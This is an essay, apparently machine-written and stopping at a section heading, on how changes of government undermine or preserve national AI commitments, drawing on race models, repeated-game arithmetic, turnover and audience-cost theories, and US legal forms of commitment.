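# Changes of government and the credibility of national AI commitments

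## What a national AI commitment is, and why race models need it to last

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told United States federal agencies to work on guidelines and rules for artificial intelligence (AI) and on cooperation with other governments. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), the outgoing administration had reported meeting nearly all of the order's deadlines. The revocation left the fate of much of that work uncertain.

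Governments promise to test AI models, restrict sales of advanced chips, fund research, or keep humans in control of weapons. Elections and other changes of leadership bring in people who did not make these promises. Companies and agencies that plan around the promises care whether they will last, and so do foreign governments. A rival deciding whether to slow its own AI programme has to judge what the other side will be doing in five or ten years, quite possibly under a different leader. Theorists who model AI races mostly leave this problem out and treat a country as a single, unchanging player.

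### Commitments, and what makes them credible

A commitment is a government's public pledge to do, or refrain from doing, something in the future. It is credible if others have reason to expect the government to keep it even when that becomes inconvenient. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and defines credibility as the rivals' belief that the government will uphold its pledge. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, that belief is justified only if honouring the pledge will be the rational choice when the time comes.

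A promise that is best to make today may not be best to keep tomorrow, a problem economists call time inconsistency. Suppose a government offers to hold back its most dangerous AI systems if a rival does the same. The offer serves the government well while the rival is deciding. Once the rival has shut down its project, the government could gain by going ahead with its own. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same problem behind many wars. Both sides would prefer some agreement to fighting, but they cannot bind themselves to its terms, and at least one may later gain by reneging. Patell and Guest think powerful AI makes the problem worse, because a country without an overwhelming advantage gives up little by promising not to exploit one, and its present conduct is poor evidence of how it would behave with one.

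Turnover, the replacement of a national leader or governing party by election or otherwise, is a separate problem from time inconsistency, in which the same people face new incentives. After turnover the incentives may be unchanged, but the decision now belongs to a successor, a leader or government that inherits the commitment and may never have liked it. Patell and Guest describe a similar problem, which they call the "type shift problem". In the standard theory of signalling, each state has a fixed "type", a set of hidden traits such as its appetite for aggression, which it can reveal through costly gestures. They write that in reality type can "oscillate wildly", because officials come and go and an individual official's aims can drift. A gesture that would convince a rival if types were fixed may then fail to convince anyone.

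A commitment survives in form if the order, law or body behind it still exists, and in substance if it still does what the government promised. A new government can preserve only the form, for example by leaving a testing institute open but giving its staff other work.

### What a successor must do to undo a promise

Governments make commitments in several forms, and some are much easier to discard than others. For the United States, the forms rank roughly as follows.

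| Form | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|
| Speech | A different speech, or silence |
| Political declaration: a joint statement by governments with no legal force | No legal step; the government stops acting on it |
| Executive order: a president's directive to federal agencies | The signature of a later president |
| Agency rule: a regulation with legal force | A new rule-making procedure, open to challenge in court |
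| Statute: a law that the legislature has passed | A new law |
| Executive agreement with another state | Sometimes the president alone; it depends on how the agreement came about |
| Treaty | Withdrawal under the treaty's terms, with the president's power to act alone in dispute |

A leader can abandon a commitment made in a speech or declaration without breaking any law, but may be deterred by an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home for failing to do what he or she publicly said. Private assurances to a foreign government carry no such cost, so Patell and Guest class them as cheap talk. They are not very confident about public assurances either, because American voters may see little reason to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seems to gain by it.

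An executive order can have the force of law, but *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a guide from the research service of the US Congress, calls such orders "impermanent, absent action by Congress". A later president can generally revoke any of them, but an order stays in effect if nobody acts against it. Wilhelm, an analyst at the same service, quotes a counsellor to George W. Bush who said in 2008 that future presidents would "have to repeal or live with" an order on budget earmarks.

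A policy becomes harder to remove once an agency has turned it into a rule. The Administrative Procedure Act prescribes steps that an agency must take before it acts, and courts can review whether it took them. Richards explains that the president's own actions are not directly reviewable under that Act. A statute is even harder to remove, since a president who dislikes it needs Congress to pass another.

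Treaties are the hardest national commitments to make, but they can still be easy to leave. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2018), two-thirds of the Senate must consent before a treaty binds the country. An executive agreement needs no such vote, though Congress may authorise one by law, which makes it a congressional-executive agreement. The US Constitution "is silent as to how treaties may be terminated", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Withdrawal from International Agreements, & More from CRS*, and Mulligan (2018), in *Withdrawal from International Agreements*, describes a long-standing debate between Congress and the presidency over the procedure. If a president can withdraw alone, a treaty is less secure domestically than an ordinary statute. Hathaway (2008) argues for giving up treaties almost entirely in favour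 of congressional-executive agreements, partly because these would be "more reliable commitments".

International law makes it somewhat harder to leave a treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) finds that the exit terms of arms-control and environmental treaties mainly regulate how one state may leave before the treaty has reached its goal. Where a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally allows withdrawal only if all parties consent, the parties meant to allow it, or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but a lost election would hardly qualify, because the change must have been unforeseen, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the state's consent, and the change must radically transform its remaining obligations.

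Finke nevertheless expects the great powers to comply with an AI agreement mainly to protect their reputations, because they would face few material penalties. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because builders have put up a frontier data centre in about that time. If an American president gave notice on inauguration day, the United States would be out of the agreement by late May.

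### A race between players who never change

A race model is a formal model in which rivals choose between speed and caution in developing a technology. Much of the later work on AI races builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version in *AI and Society*, 2016). In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

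Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. It also adds ε to the danger in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in *n*. The team stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that number is above 1.

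With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same values, each chooses a safety level of one fifth, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity in the two-team race is halved, both teams choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between nations, and they mention agreements that would move the teams away from the dangerous equilibrium. But in their model each team chooses once, and *e* is a constant. If the teams are countries, *e* depends on who governs them. If both countries elected harder-line governments and *e* rose from 0.5 back to 1, the same race would go from no danger to an even chance of disaster. The model doesn't include the likelihood of such a change, or what a cautious team should do if it expects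 one.

This assumes a unitary actor, a country treated as one decision-maker with fixed preferences. Later models of rivalry between states keep that assumption. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two rational, self-interested states that choose whether to race or to pause. A pause can be stable if the states see losing control of a superintelligent AI as harmful enough. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and opinion polls to argue that this perceived harm is rising, but a new government with different advisers could quickly lower it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models "two competing economies", and each one's payoff is its own AI capability minus a multiple of the other's.

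Scholars of war have noted that treating a state as a single actor can hide a cause of fighting. Powell describes fighting that results when power shifts between factions inside a country and they cannot commit to a division of its wealth. He remarks that this fighting would not occur "if the states were unitary actors".

The role-playing game Intelligence Rising does include elections in the race. Participants act as the American and Chinese governments and as AI companies, and every two turns, which represent four years, a dice roll weighted by events decides a US election. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) looks back on 43 games. It reports that when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, other states could often no longer rely on existing agreements, while the Chinese side tended to act more consistently.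 These findings rest on the facilitators' recollections and reflect how players imagined each president. The facilitators admit that even American players were not adept at switching from one party's president to the other's. The games therefore show that informed people expect turnover to damage agreements, but they are weak evidence that it does.

### The prisoner's dilemma, played every year

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest way to see how much depends on whether a commitment lasts. Two countries have agreed to slow down. If both keep the agreement, each gets 3. If both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. When the game is played once, a country gets more by breaking the agreement whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps it, and 1 instead of 0 if the other breaks it. Both therefore break the agreement and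 get 1 each, when they could have had 3.

Not everyone accepts that AI races are prisoner's dilemmas. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) directly disputes the claim that racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Roussel and colleagues note that other writers see a trust dilemma, in which restraint is the sound choice for both sides but mistrust gets in the way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two reckless players do better than two careful ones in any single round, and only accumulated risk turns the race into a dilemma. Over a whole race, two careful players expect 59 points each and two reckless ones expect 68 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk that recklessness builds up, so mutual caution comes out ahead once *p* exceeds about 13%. The plain prisoner's dilemma is still a useful test because the temptation to cheat is present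 throughout.

Now let the two countries play every year, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. Suppose also that a single breach ends cooperation for good. A government that keeps the agreement can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A government that breaks it gets 5 once and 1 in every later year:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

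Keeping the commitment is at least as good as breaking it when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ 1/2. Cheating gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later year, and when δ = 1/2 the weighted losses equal the gain.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, get a related result from a much richer model. Two developers adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of a common disaster appears when the leader's capability outruns safety. When the developers discount the future less, holding back is an equilibrium under a wider range of conditions, meaning that neither developer gains by departing from it alone. In the model, the threat of racing later can also keep both developers slow now. Fudenberg and Koh model the developers as profit-maximising firms, but think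 the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

In both models one long-lived player collects the rewards of patience and suffers the punishment for cheating. A firm may roughly fit that description, but a president with three years left does not, because the later payoffs of 3 or 1 will go to successors. Reversal risk, the probability that a government abandons a commitment in a given period, also makes next year's 3 less certain and so raises the required δ above one half. Changes of leader also give a rival two ways to punish cheating, which would be identical if each country were a unitary actor. The rival can end cooperation for good, which punishes every later government for what one leader did, or it can use leader-specific punishment, refusing to cooperate with the leader who broke the promise but remaining willing to cooperate with that leader's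 successor.

### Three views of what lasts

On one view, no government can bind the next. A successor has the same powers as its predecessor, so a promise lasts only while its makers are in office, plus the time it takes to undo it legally. A second view is that accountable governments keep their promises because voters, legislatures and courts punish a breach, whether by the leader who made the promise or by a successor. A third view is that a commitment lasts while it serves the interests of the supporting coalition, the groups in society whose backing keeps a leader in office, so a new leader with the same backers will leave it alone.

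These views lead to different testable predictions. If the first is right, promises should fail when leaders change, and most often where elections are frequent. If the second is right, democracies should be more reliable partners, and voters should object when a leader drops a predecessor's promise. If interests determine whether commitments last, a change of leader should matter far less than a change of coalition, and some commitments should collapse mid-term under the government that made them.

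## The view that no government can bind the next

People who take this view treat a government's promise as a forecast of what later governments will choose to do. Their argument begins with a result that holds even without a change of government. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a society that agrees on its goals and a government that shares those goals and knows exactly what its policies will do. If that government always takes the best action available at the time, society is worse off than if the government had followed a fixed rule.

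"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be better not to build houses. The government announces that it will build no dams there. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once houses stand on the plain, the government will want to protect them, so they build there and the government builds the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Inventors spend money on research because they expect a patent, but once the invention exists, the public gains most if the government refuses the patent and lets everyone copy it. A country that closes an AI project in return for a rival's promise of restraint takes a similar risk, because the rival may gain by breaking the promise once the project is closed.

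In both examples, people act on what they expect the government to do later. By the time the government decides, they have already acted, so it no longer has a reason to consider how their expectations influenced them. Kydland and Prescott write that "there is no mechanism to induce future policymakers" to take this influence into account, and stress that the government isn't being short-sighted. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the result holds even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't depend on social conflict.

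The problem is worse when a successor has different preferences. A government that stays in office may want people to believe its next promise, but a successor may feel no shame about breaking another leader's promise. Kydland and Prescott also note that a change of administration immediately alters people's expectations.

Even so, a successor with different preferences will not abandon every agreement. *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith, 2022) models a foreign power that cooperates in return for a concession *x* between 0 and 1. A leader gets θ − *x*² from a deal, where θ is the value the leader places on cooperation, and 0 without one. In the paper, θ is 1/2 for a dovish leader and 1/4 for a hawkish one. A deal at *x* = 2/3 is worth 1/2 − 4/9 = 1/18 to the dove, who would keep it. It is worth 1/4 − 4/9 = −7/36 to the hawk, who would rather leave and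 can use that threat to get easier terms. At *x* = 1/3 the hawk gets 5/36 and stays. The hawk may still ask for better terms, but the foreign power can refuse because the hawk would not carry out a threat to leave.

Melnick and Smith use the Iran nuclear deal as their example. Barack Obama's government concluded it in 2015, and Trump, who had campaigned against its terms, withdrew in May 2018. In their model, an incumbent can pass on a deal that the successor likes less than the incumbent did, as long as the successor still prefers it to no deal.

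### What a rival does about the next leader

The political scientist Scott Wolford has built three models of crises between a state whose leader may change and a foreign rival. Wolford (2007), in *The Turnover Trap*, assumes that successive leaders of a state may differ in resolve, meaning their willingness to fight rather than give way, and that each leader's resolve is known only to that leader. The rival therefore has to learn about each new leader's resolve, whatever it had learned about the last one's. In the model, how leaders bargain and the outcome of any conflict also affect their chances of staying in office.

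Amanda Licht, a later co-author of Wolford's, describes the sequence in Binghamton University's *Turnover test*. The rival presses the new leader to see whether he or she is weak enough to make concessions. A weak leader can expect larger demands later if he or she gives way, and so behaves more aggressively than an experienced leader of similar resolve. The rival and the new leader both take steps that make war more likely, though they would prefer to avoid it.

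A made-up example shows why a weak leader would bluff. Suppose that giving way to a demand does 2 units of harm, and that a leader who gives way once will face the same demand in each of the next three years. Standing firm carries a one-in-five chance of a war that does 20 units of harm, an expected harm of 4, but otherwise ends the demands. In the first year, giving way would do 8 units of harm in all, so even a leader who does not want war stands firm. In the last year, it would do only 2, so the same leader gives way. The rival learns little from firmness in the first year, because weak and strong leaders both stand firm then.

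In the second model the successor's resolve matters as much as the incumbent's. Wolford (2012), in *Incumbents, successors, and crisis bargaining*, has an incumbent bargain with an adversary over something both want. The terms affect the incumbent's survival in office, and a successor, if one takes over, can renegotiate them. The key assumption is that leaders cannot commit themselves to carry out policies they inherit. Three results follow:

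- If the successor would be about as resolute as the incumbent, an incumbent who fears losing office may demand more than the adversary will concede, and the result is war.
- If the successor would be more resolute, the adversary may make concessions that it could have avoided, simply to keep the softer incumbent in office.
- If the successor would be less resolute, the adversary may attack to bring the incumbent down sooner and get better bargains afterwards.

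In the last of these models, a government's preference for peace does not protect it from attack. *Wars of Succession* (Wolford 2018) models a foreign state facing a dovish incumbent whom a hawk may replace. A leader's attributes affect how a war would turn out, so a change of leader can suddenly shift bargaining power. The foreign state knows that the dove prefers peace but attacks anyway, because a peaceful settlement would not survive the hawk, while a decisive enough war can protect a settlement from later renegotiation.

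Powell had already traced several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power, and his arithmetic helps explain this one. If a state would win a war with probability *p*, and war destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to that state, and it will reject any settlement worth less. Suppose that war destroys a fifth of the stakes and that the foreign state has a 75% chance of beating the dove but only a 25% chance of beating the hawk. Fighting is then worth 0.6 a year to the foreign state against the dove and 0.2 against the hawk.

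If the stakes last three years and the hawk takes over after the first, the dove can offer the foreign state at most everything for one year, since the hawk will then cut its share to 0.2 a year. Peace is therefore worth no more than 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 to the foreign state. A war now is worth 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 if its result outlasts the dove. If the hawk instead has only a probability *q* of taking over, and a dove who stays would give no more than 0.6 a year after the first, peace is worth up to 2.2 − 0.8*q*. The foreign state then does better by going to war if *q* is above one half.

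This reasoning holds only if a successor cannot undo the result of the war. That is plausible for captured territory but less so for destroyed computing capacity, because builders can put up a new data centre quickly.

### Which changes of leader are dangerous

In the models, a new leader is a source of uncertainty, but some new leaders create much less uncertainty than others. Wu, Licht and Wolford (2021), in *Same as the Old Boss?*, argue that the most dangerous are democratic leaders with no connection to their predecessor's supporting coalition and autocrats who inherit their predecessor's coalition. In a sample of strategic rivals from 1918 to 2007, the probability that a dispute would escalate fell over a leader's time in office only for these two kinds of leader.

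Licht attributes this to domestic politics. A democratic leader from a new party is usually secure until the next election, so foreign rivals expect to deal with that leader for years and want to learn how he or she will behave. A democratic successor from the same party serves the same constituencies and is therefore predictable. An autocrat who has seized power violently may be busy with enemies at home and may not last, so rivals have little reason to test him. An autocrat who inherits a secure regime has more freedom to act abroad. Licht's examples are Bashar al-Assad, who took over from his father in 2000, and the exchange of threats in 2017 between Kim Jong Un and Trump, who was newly in office and from a different party than his predecessor.

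This classification puts an American president who takes over from the other party in one of the two dangerous groups, and a Chinese leader groomed by the existing leadership in the other. But the findings concern disputes that escalate, and a government can drop an agreement without starting such a dispute. A decline over time would also appear if reckless leaders tended to lose office early.

The prospect of a new leader can also keep the peace. Powell observes that a state may prefer war when deterring a threat for ever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. Suppose deterrence costs 1 a year, a war to remove the threat costs 8, and a government gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the one before. Deterrence for ever costs 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which is more than the war, so the government attacks. If there is also a 10% chance each year that a new leader on the other side will end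 the threat, the expected cost of deterrence falls to 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3, which is less than the war, so it makes sense to wait. Evidence on rival states fits this reasoning, as states put up with a costly peace for longer when an adversary's leadership looks likely to change.

A change of government can therefore make a rival more or less patient, depending on whom it expects next. In Wolford's 2018 model, the foreign state attacks the dove because it fears a worse successor. A state that hopes for a better successor has a reason to wait, but in the 2012 model even that hope can lead to an attack if a war would bring the successor to power sooner.

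### Agreements written with the next election in view

Leaders who sign agreements can also anticipate the next election. *Reelection and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt 2018) models a foreign government that offers a payment or other concession for a joint project, such as a climate agreement. The domestic government accepts or refuses. After an election, an unforeseen event, such as civil unrest, raises or lowers the project's value at home. The winner then keeps the inherited terms, renegotiates them or withdraws.

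In one numerical case the project is worth −1 to the new domestic government and 2 to the foreign one, and the inherited payment is 0.5. The event changes the project's value to the new government by anything from −1.5 to 1.5, with every value equally likely. The new government keeps the terms if the event adds at least 0.5, which has a one-in-three chance. The agreement collapses if the event takes away more than 1, which has a one-in-six chance, because the two sides together then have nothing to gain. In the remaining half of cases the new government can credibly threaten to leave, and the foreign government pays more to keep it in.

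If the original payment had been 1 instead of 0.5, the chance that the terms survive unchanged would rise from one third to one half, while the chance of collapse would stay at one sixth. A more generous offer makes the terms of a deal more likely to survive, but it cannot save a deal that no longer benefits the two sides jointly. The model also assumes that renegotiation costs nothing, so it probably understates how often a deal worth saving would collapse. Buisseret and Bernhardt give an example of successful renegotiation from Britain. A Conservative government took the country into the European Economic Community in 1973, and the Labour government that entered office in 1974 reopened the terms, won concessions and stayed in.

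If voters take the agreement into account, the timing of the election matters. A friendly incumbent and the foreign government both want terms good enough that voters will re-elect the friendly party to protect them. Close to an election, they may sign a deal that would otherwise not be worth signing. Good terms work against a hostile incumbent by giving voters a reason to choose a friendlier party that will preserve them. Buisseret and Bernhardt therefore expect hostile governments to sign nothing when an election is near. Melnick and Smith find that a hawk facing forward-looking voters may accept worse terms than a dove would, since voters who want to escape a bad deal need a hawk to renegotiate it.

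Incumbents may also choose a promise that their opponents will break. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2020) models a country that promises to cut pollution and faces a sanction if it fails to. The incumbent negotiates the sanction with a foreign country before an election, and the winner then either complies or accepts the sanction. A green party loses least by complying, the median voter loses more and a brown party loses most. Suppose these losses are 2, 5 and 8.

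With a sanction of 9, both parties would comply, so the treaty gives voters no reason to prefer either. A green incumbent prefers a sanction of 6. Only the green party would then comply, and the median voter prefers complying, at a loss of 5, to a sanction of 6, which favours the green party. A brown incumbent prefers a sanction of 4. Again only the green party would comply, but the median voter would rather take the sanction, which favours the brown party. When re-election matters enough to them, incumbents of both parties therefore sign weak treaties, which a successor may or may not honour. They also promise more than they would without an election ahead. The working-paper version (2016) explains this as an attempt to compensate for the chance that the next government will not comply, and mentions Canada, which ratified the Kyoto climate agreement and then reneged.

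This result counts against the claim that no government can bind the next. In the model, a large enough sanction binds both parties, but incumbents choose not to use it. However, Battaglini and Harstad assume that the foreign country will impose the sanction if a government breaks the commitment. A later government in that country may not want to carry out a threat to punish a great power over AI.

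### Successors often keep what they could drop

The main objection is that a new government may have the power to drop a promise but no reason to. Margaret Thatcher won a rebate on Britain's contribution to the European budget in 1984, and it stayed in place until 2005, through changes of government in Britain and across Europe. Licht notes that scholars often expect a change of democratic leader to make little difference to trade, alliance commitments or the ending of sanctions. Arms sales also appear less sensitive to turnover than expected. Mehrl (2025), in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, used worldwide data on leadership changes and arms orders and found no support for the expected effect.

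Defenders of the view can answer that the record overstates how well governments can bind their successors. Wu and Wolford (2018), in *Leaders, States, and Reputations*, point out a bias in research on reputation and war. States avoid the situations in which a bad reputation would hurt them, so the harm rarely shows up in the data. The record of promises could be biased in a similar way. If governments never sign the agreements that a successor would be most likely to break, the agreements they do sign will look durable.

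Their other reply is that a rival has to decide before it knows who the successor will be. Even if most past pledges had survived a change of leader, the rival would be exposed if the next leader broke this one. It could threaten the leader-specific punishment that *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* examines, but punishing the leader would not recover what the rival had already given up.

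The reply is right about the risk but does not show that it should prevent an agreement. In Buisseret and Bernhardt's simplest case, where the deal has no effect on the election, the two sides sign whenever the project is worth doing now, however uncertain they are about the next government, because they can stop later without losing what they have gained. A joint programme to test AI models might fit that description, but a pause in a country's most advanced AI work would not if a rival could use the time to gain a permanent lead.

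## The view that accountable governments keep their word

Elections bring in successors who may drop a promise, but they also let voters punish a leader who breaks one. People who trust democratic promises think the punishment matters more. In their view, a leader who can easily lose office has the most to fear from breaking a promise, so foreign governments have better reason to believe that leader than to believe a dictator.

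### The price of backing down

The best-known version of the argument began as a theory about threats. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side hopes the other will give up first. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation continues.

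Suppose that war would do a leader 4 units of harm and that the audience cost of backing down rises by 1 unit a week. For the first four weeks, backing down would do the leader less harm than fighting, so the leader may be bluffing. After that, the leader would rather fight than back down. A leader for whom war would do 12 units of harm would need twelve weeks to reach that point and would be more likely to back down before then, so an adversary learns something from each week a leader holds out. If the audience cost rose by only a quarter of a unit a week, as it might for a dictator who controls the press, even the first leader would need sixteen weeks.

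In Fearon's model, who backs down once a crisis has begun depends on which leader faces the higher audience cost. Observable military strength and interests have no direct effect. Fearon concludes that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states can.

A public stand can commit even a leader who did not expect to act on it. Smith's *Personalizing Crises* takes an example from Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962, President Kennedy declared that he would never allow offensive weapons in Cuba, after intelligence officials had assured him that the Soviet Union had no plans to put missiles there. When the missiles turned up, his declaration committed him to getting them removed.

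*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* reports that audience costs depend on press freedom, the rules for appointing or removing the executive, and historical rivalries, as well as on whether a country is a democracy. Higher audience costs encourage a country to start disputes, because its opponent expects it to stand firm, but they also discourage opponents from starting them. The paper's estimates imply that higher audience costs would make the world more peaceful overall.

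Fearon's argument concerns leaders who threaten to fight, whereas a government that promises to slow its AI work is promising restraint. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a broken promise to an adversary, but they cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which found that audience costs can make reassurances credible too. Either way, the argument holds only if voters have a reason to punish a breach that benefits their country.

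### Punishing the leader instead of the country

In March 1999 President Bill Clinton said that the United States had no quarrel with the people of Yugoslavia, only with the policy of its leaders. McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, work out what happens if governments act on such statements through leader-specific punishment, which ends when the cheating leader leaves office. Such punishment gives voters a reason to remove a leader even for a breach they wanted.

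McGillivray and Smith add two features to the yearly prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A leader gets the same payoff as the country plus a bonus *v* for each year in office, and citizens can replace their leader after each year's result at a cost *K*. This cost is low where they can hold an election and high where they need an uprising. Leaders cooperate unless one of them has cheated before, meaning that he or she broke the agreement while the other side kept it.

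Suppose a leader has just cheated. If the citizens keep that leader, the other country will refuse to cooperate and they will get 1 in every later year. If they replace the leader, they pay *K* but get 3 in every later year. They therefore gain by replacing the leader if

*K* ≤ 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2δ/(1 − δ).

A leader who expects this will weigh the 2 extra points from cheating now against the loss of *v* in every later year. The successor will restore cooperation, so the country's later payoffs are the same either way. The leader keeps the agreement if

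*v*δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/(2 + *v*).

Under leader-specific punishment, if office is worth 6 a year, cooperation requires δ to be at least 1/4, compared with 1/2 when one breach ends cooperation for good. Leader-specific punishment makes cooperation easier only if office is worth more than 2 a year, the difference between mutual restraint and mutual racing. McGillivray and Smith believe that leaders generally value office that highly.

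A δ of 0.4 is too low for a lasting agreement between unitary actors. At this value, citizens will replace a leader who cheats if they lose no more than 2 × 0.4/0.6, or about 1.3, by doing so. If they would lose 1, a leader who values office at 6 keeps the agreement. If they would lose 5, they leave a cheating leader in office and the agreement fails.

Both leaders must be easy to remove, because each country has to trust the other. If either is secure, δ must again be at least one half. On this reasoning, leader-specific punishment would add nothing to a US-China agreement if Chinese leaders are too hard to remove. McGillivray and Smith divide leaders sharply into accountable and unaccountable to keep the model simple, but they accept that every real leader is accountable to some extent. The formula also assumes that an honest leader can stay in office. An American president in the last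 year of a final term has no later years in office to lose, so the threat of removal does not deter them.

In the model, voters can gain from a breach. If their leader cheats and they replace the leader at once, they get 5 − *K* that year instead of 3, so they come out ahead if *K* is below 2, and cooperation resumes the next year. They still remove the leader, so McGillivray and Smith call breaking an agreement "political suicide" for an accountable leader even when the public favours it. But the other country can forgive the breach only because it has lost a single year's payoff. If a year of unrestrained AI work gave the cheating country a permanent lead, replacing its leader would not remove that lead.

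Leader-specific punishment also gives countries a way to resume cooperation. After the Gulf War, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered money and trade to the government of his son Abdullah, although McGillivray and Smith saw few signs that its policies would differ. A threat to end cooperation permanently is less believable, because both countries would soon want to drop the punishment. Smith adds that a government has to say openly that its quarrel is with one leader, so that citizens know that removing the leader will end the punishment.

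The theory is hard to test directly, because leaders who expect to lose office for cheating will avoid cheating. McGillivray and Smith suggest that John Major's British government may have been an exception. In September 1992 it left the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which limited how far currencies could move against each other, and became generally uncooperative on European integration. Support for the government fell by about 15 percent and stayed below Labour's, even though the economy was doing well and voters generally preferred the government's position on Europe. But voters may simply have blamed Major for mishandling the currency. McGillivray and Smith later tested the theory more broadly in a study of trade.

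### How much an accountable leader can promise

McGillivray and Smith's *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (2005) adds two features of real agreements: leaders choose how much to cooperate, not just whether to, and they cannot always tell whether a partner has complied. Leaders whom citizens can easily replace can credibly commit to deeper and more reliable cooperation, because they would lose their jobs if caught breaking an agreement.

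The earlier numbers illustrate why. With δ = 0.4 and office worth 6, a leader who loses office gives up 6 × 0.4/0.6 = 4. The gain from cheating is 2, so if the other country would detect it half the time, the expected loss equals the gain and the agreement just holds. Suppose the two countries want a deeper agreement that requires more restraint and raises the gain from cheating to 4. That agreement holds only if detection is certain. A leader who values office at 3 gives up only 2 by losing it, so even the shallower agreement requires certain detection.

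Breaches of AI agreements are particularly hard to detect. Patell and Guest describe verification technology as being at a relatively early stage, and checking that a country has no secret AI systems might require tracking large amounts of its computing power. Voters cannot punish a breach that nobody discovers, so elections give a government more reason to keep an agreement on something visible, such as the construction of very large data centres, than a promise about how it uses the AI models it already has.

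### Institutions that slow a reversal

In the models so far, a country keeps its promises because a leader fears losing office. An older argument relies more on habits and institutions that outlast leaders. In *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations*, Gaubatz (1996) disputes the long-standing belief that changeable public opinion makes democracies unreliable, arguing that public preferences are steadier than critics suppose. When democratic leaders change, the civil service and the rules for making foreign policy stay much the same, while a change of ruler elsewhere can be more abrupt. Respect for law at home can carry over to agreements abroad, and open politics lets foreign governments see opposition to an agreement before it brings the agreement down.

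Gaubatz found that alliances between democracies lasted longer than alliances between non-democracies or between a democracy and a non-democracy. This fits his argument, but democracies may also have stayed allied because they had the same enemies. The result is less encouraging for an agreement between the United States and China, which would pair a democracy with a non-democracy.

Lisa Martin's *Democratic Commitments* (2000) gives legislatures the central role in making international commitments credible. If a president makes a deal alone, the legislature may refuse to fund it or pass the laws it needs. If legislators take part from the start, foreign governments can judge from their support or opposition what the country is likely to carry out. Involving the legislature can make an agreement harder to reach but more credible afterwards. How far this restrains a successor depends on how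 much of the agreement the successor needs legislators to undo. Courts can also delay a reversal when a government has to follow set procedures, as it does to repeal an agency rule.

Patell and Guest apply this reasoning to a promise not to use powerful AI to attack a rival. Congress could require the president to consult it before using force against a foreign state, which would give opponents of an attack a formal chance to object. The requirement would also apply to the next president. However, presidents have often used force without asking Congress first, and several bills to strengthen its role have failed.

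Congress can extend a promise beyond one presidency by putting it into law, but the wording has to account for ways a later president might get around it. The proposed War Powers Consultation Act of 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation "involving members of the armed forces" that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that an attack with AI-derived weapons might take less than a week and involve no human troops.

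### Four kinds of costly signal

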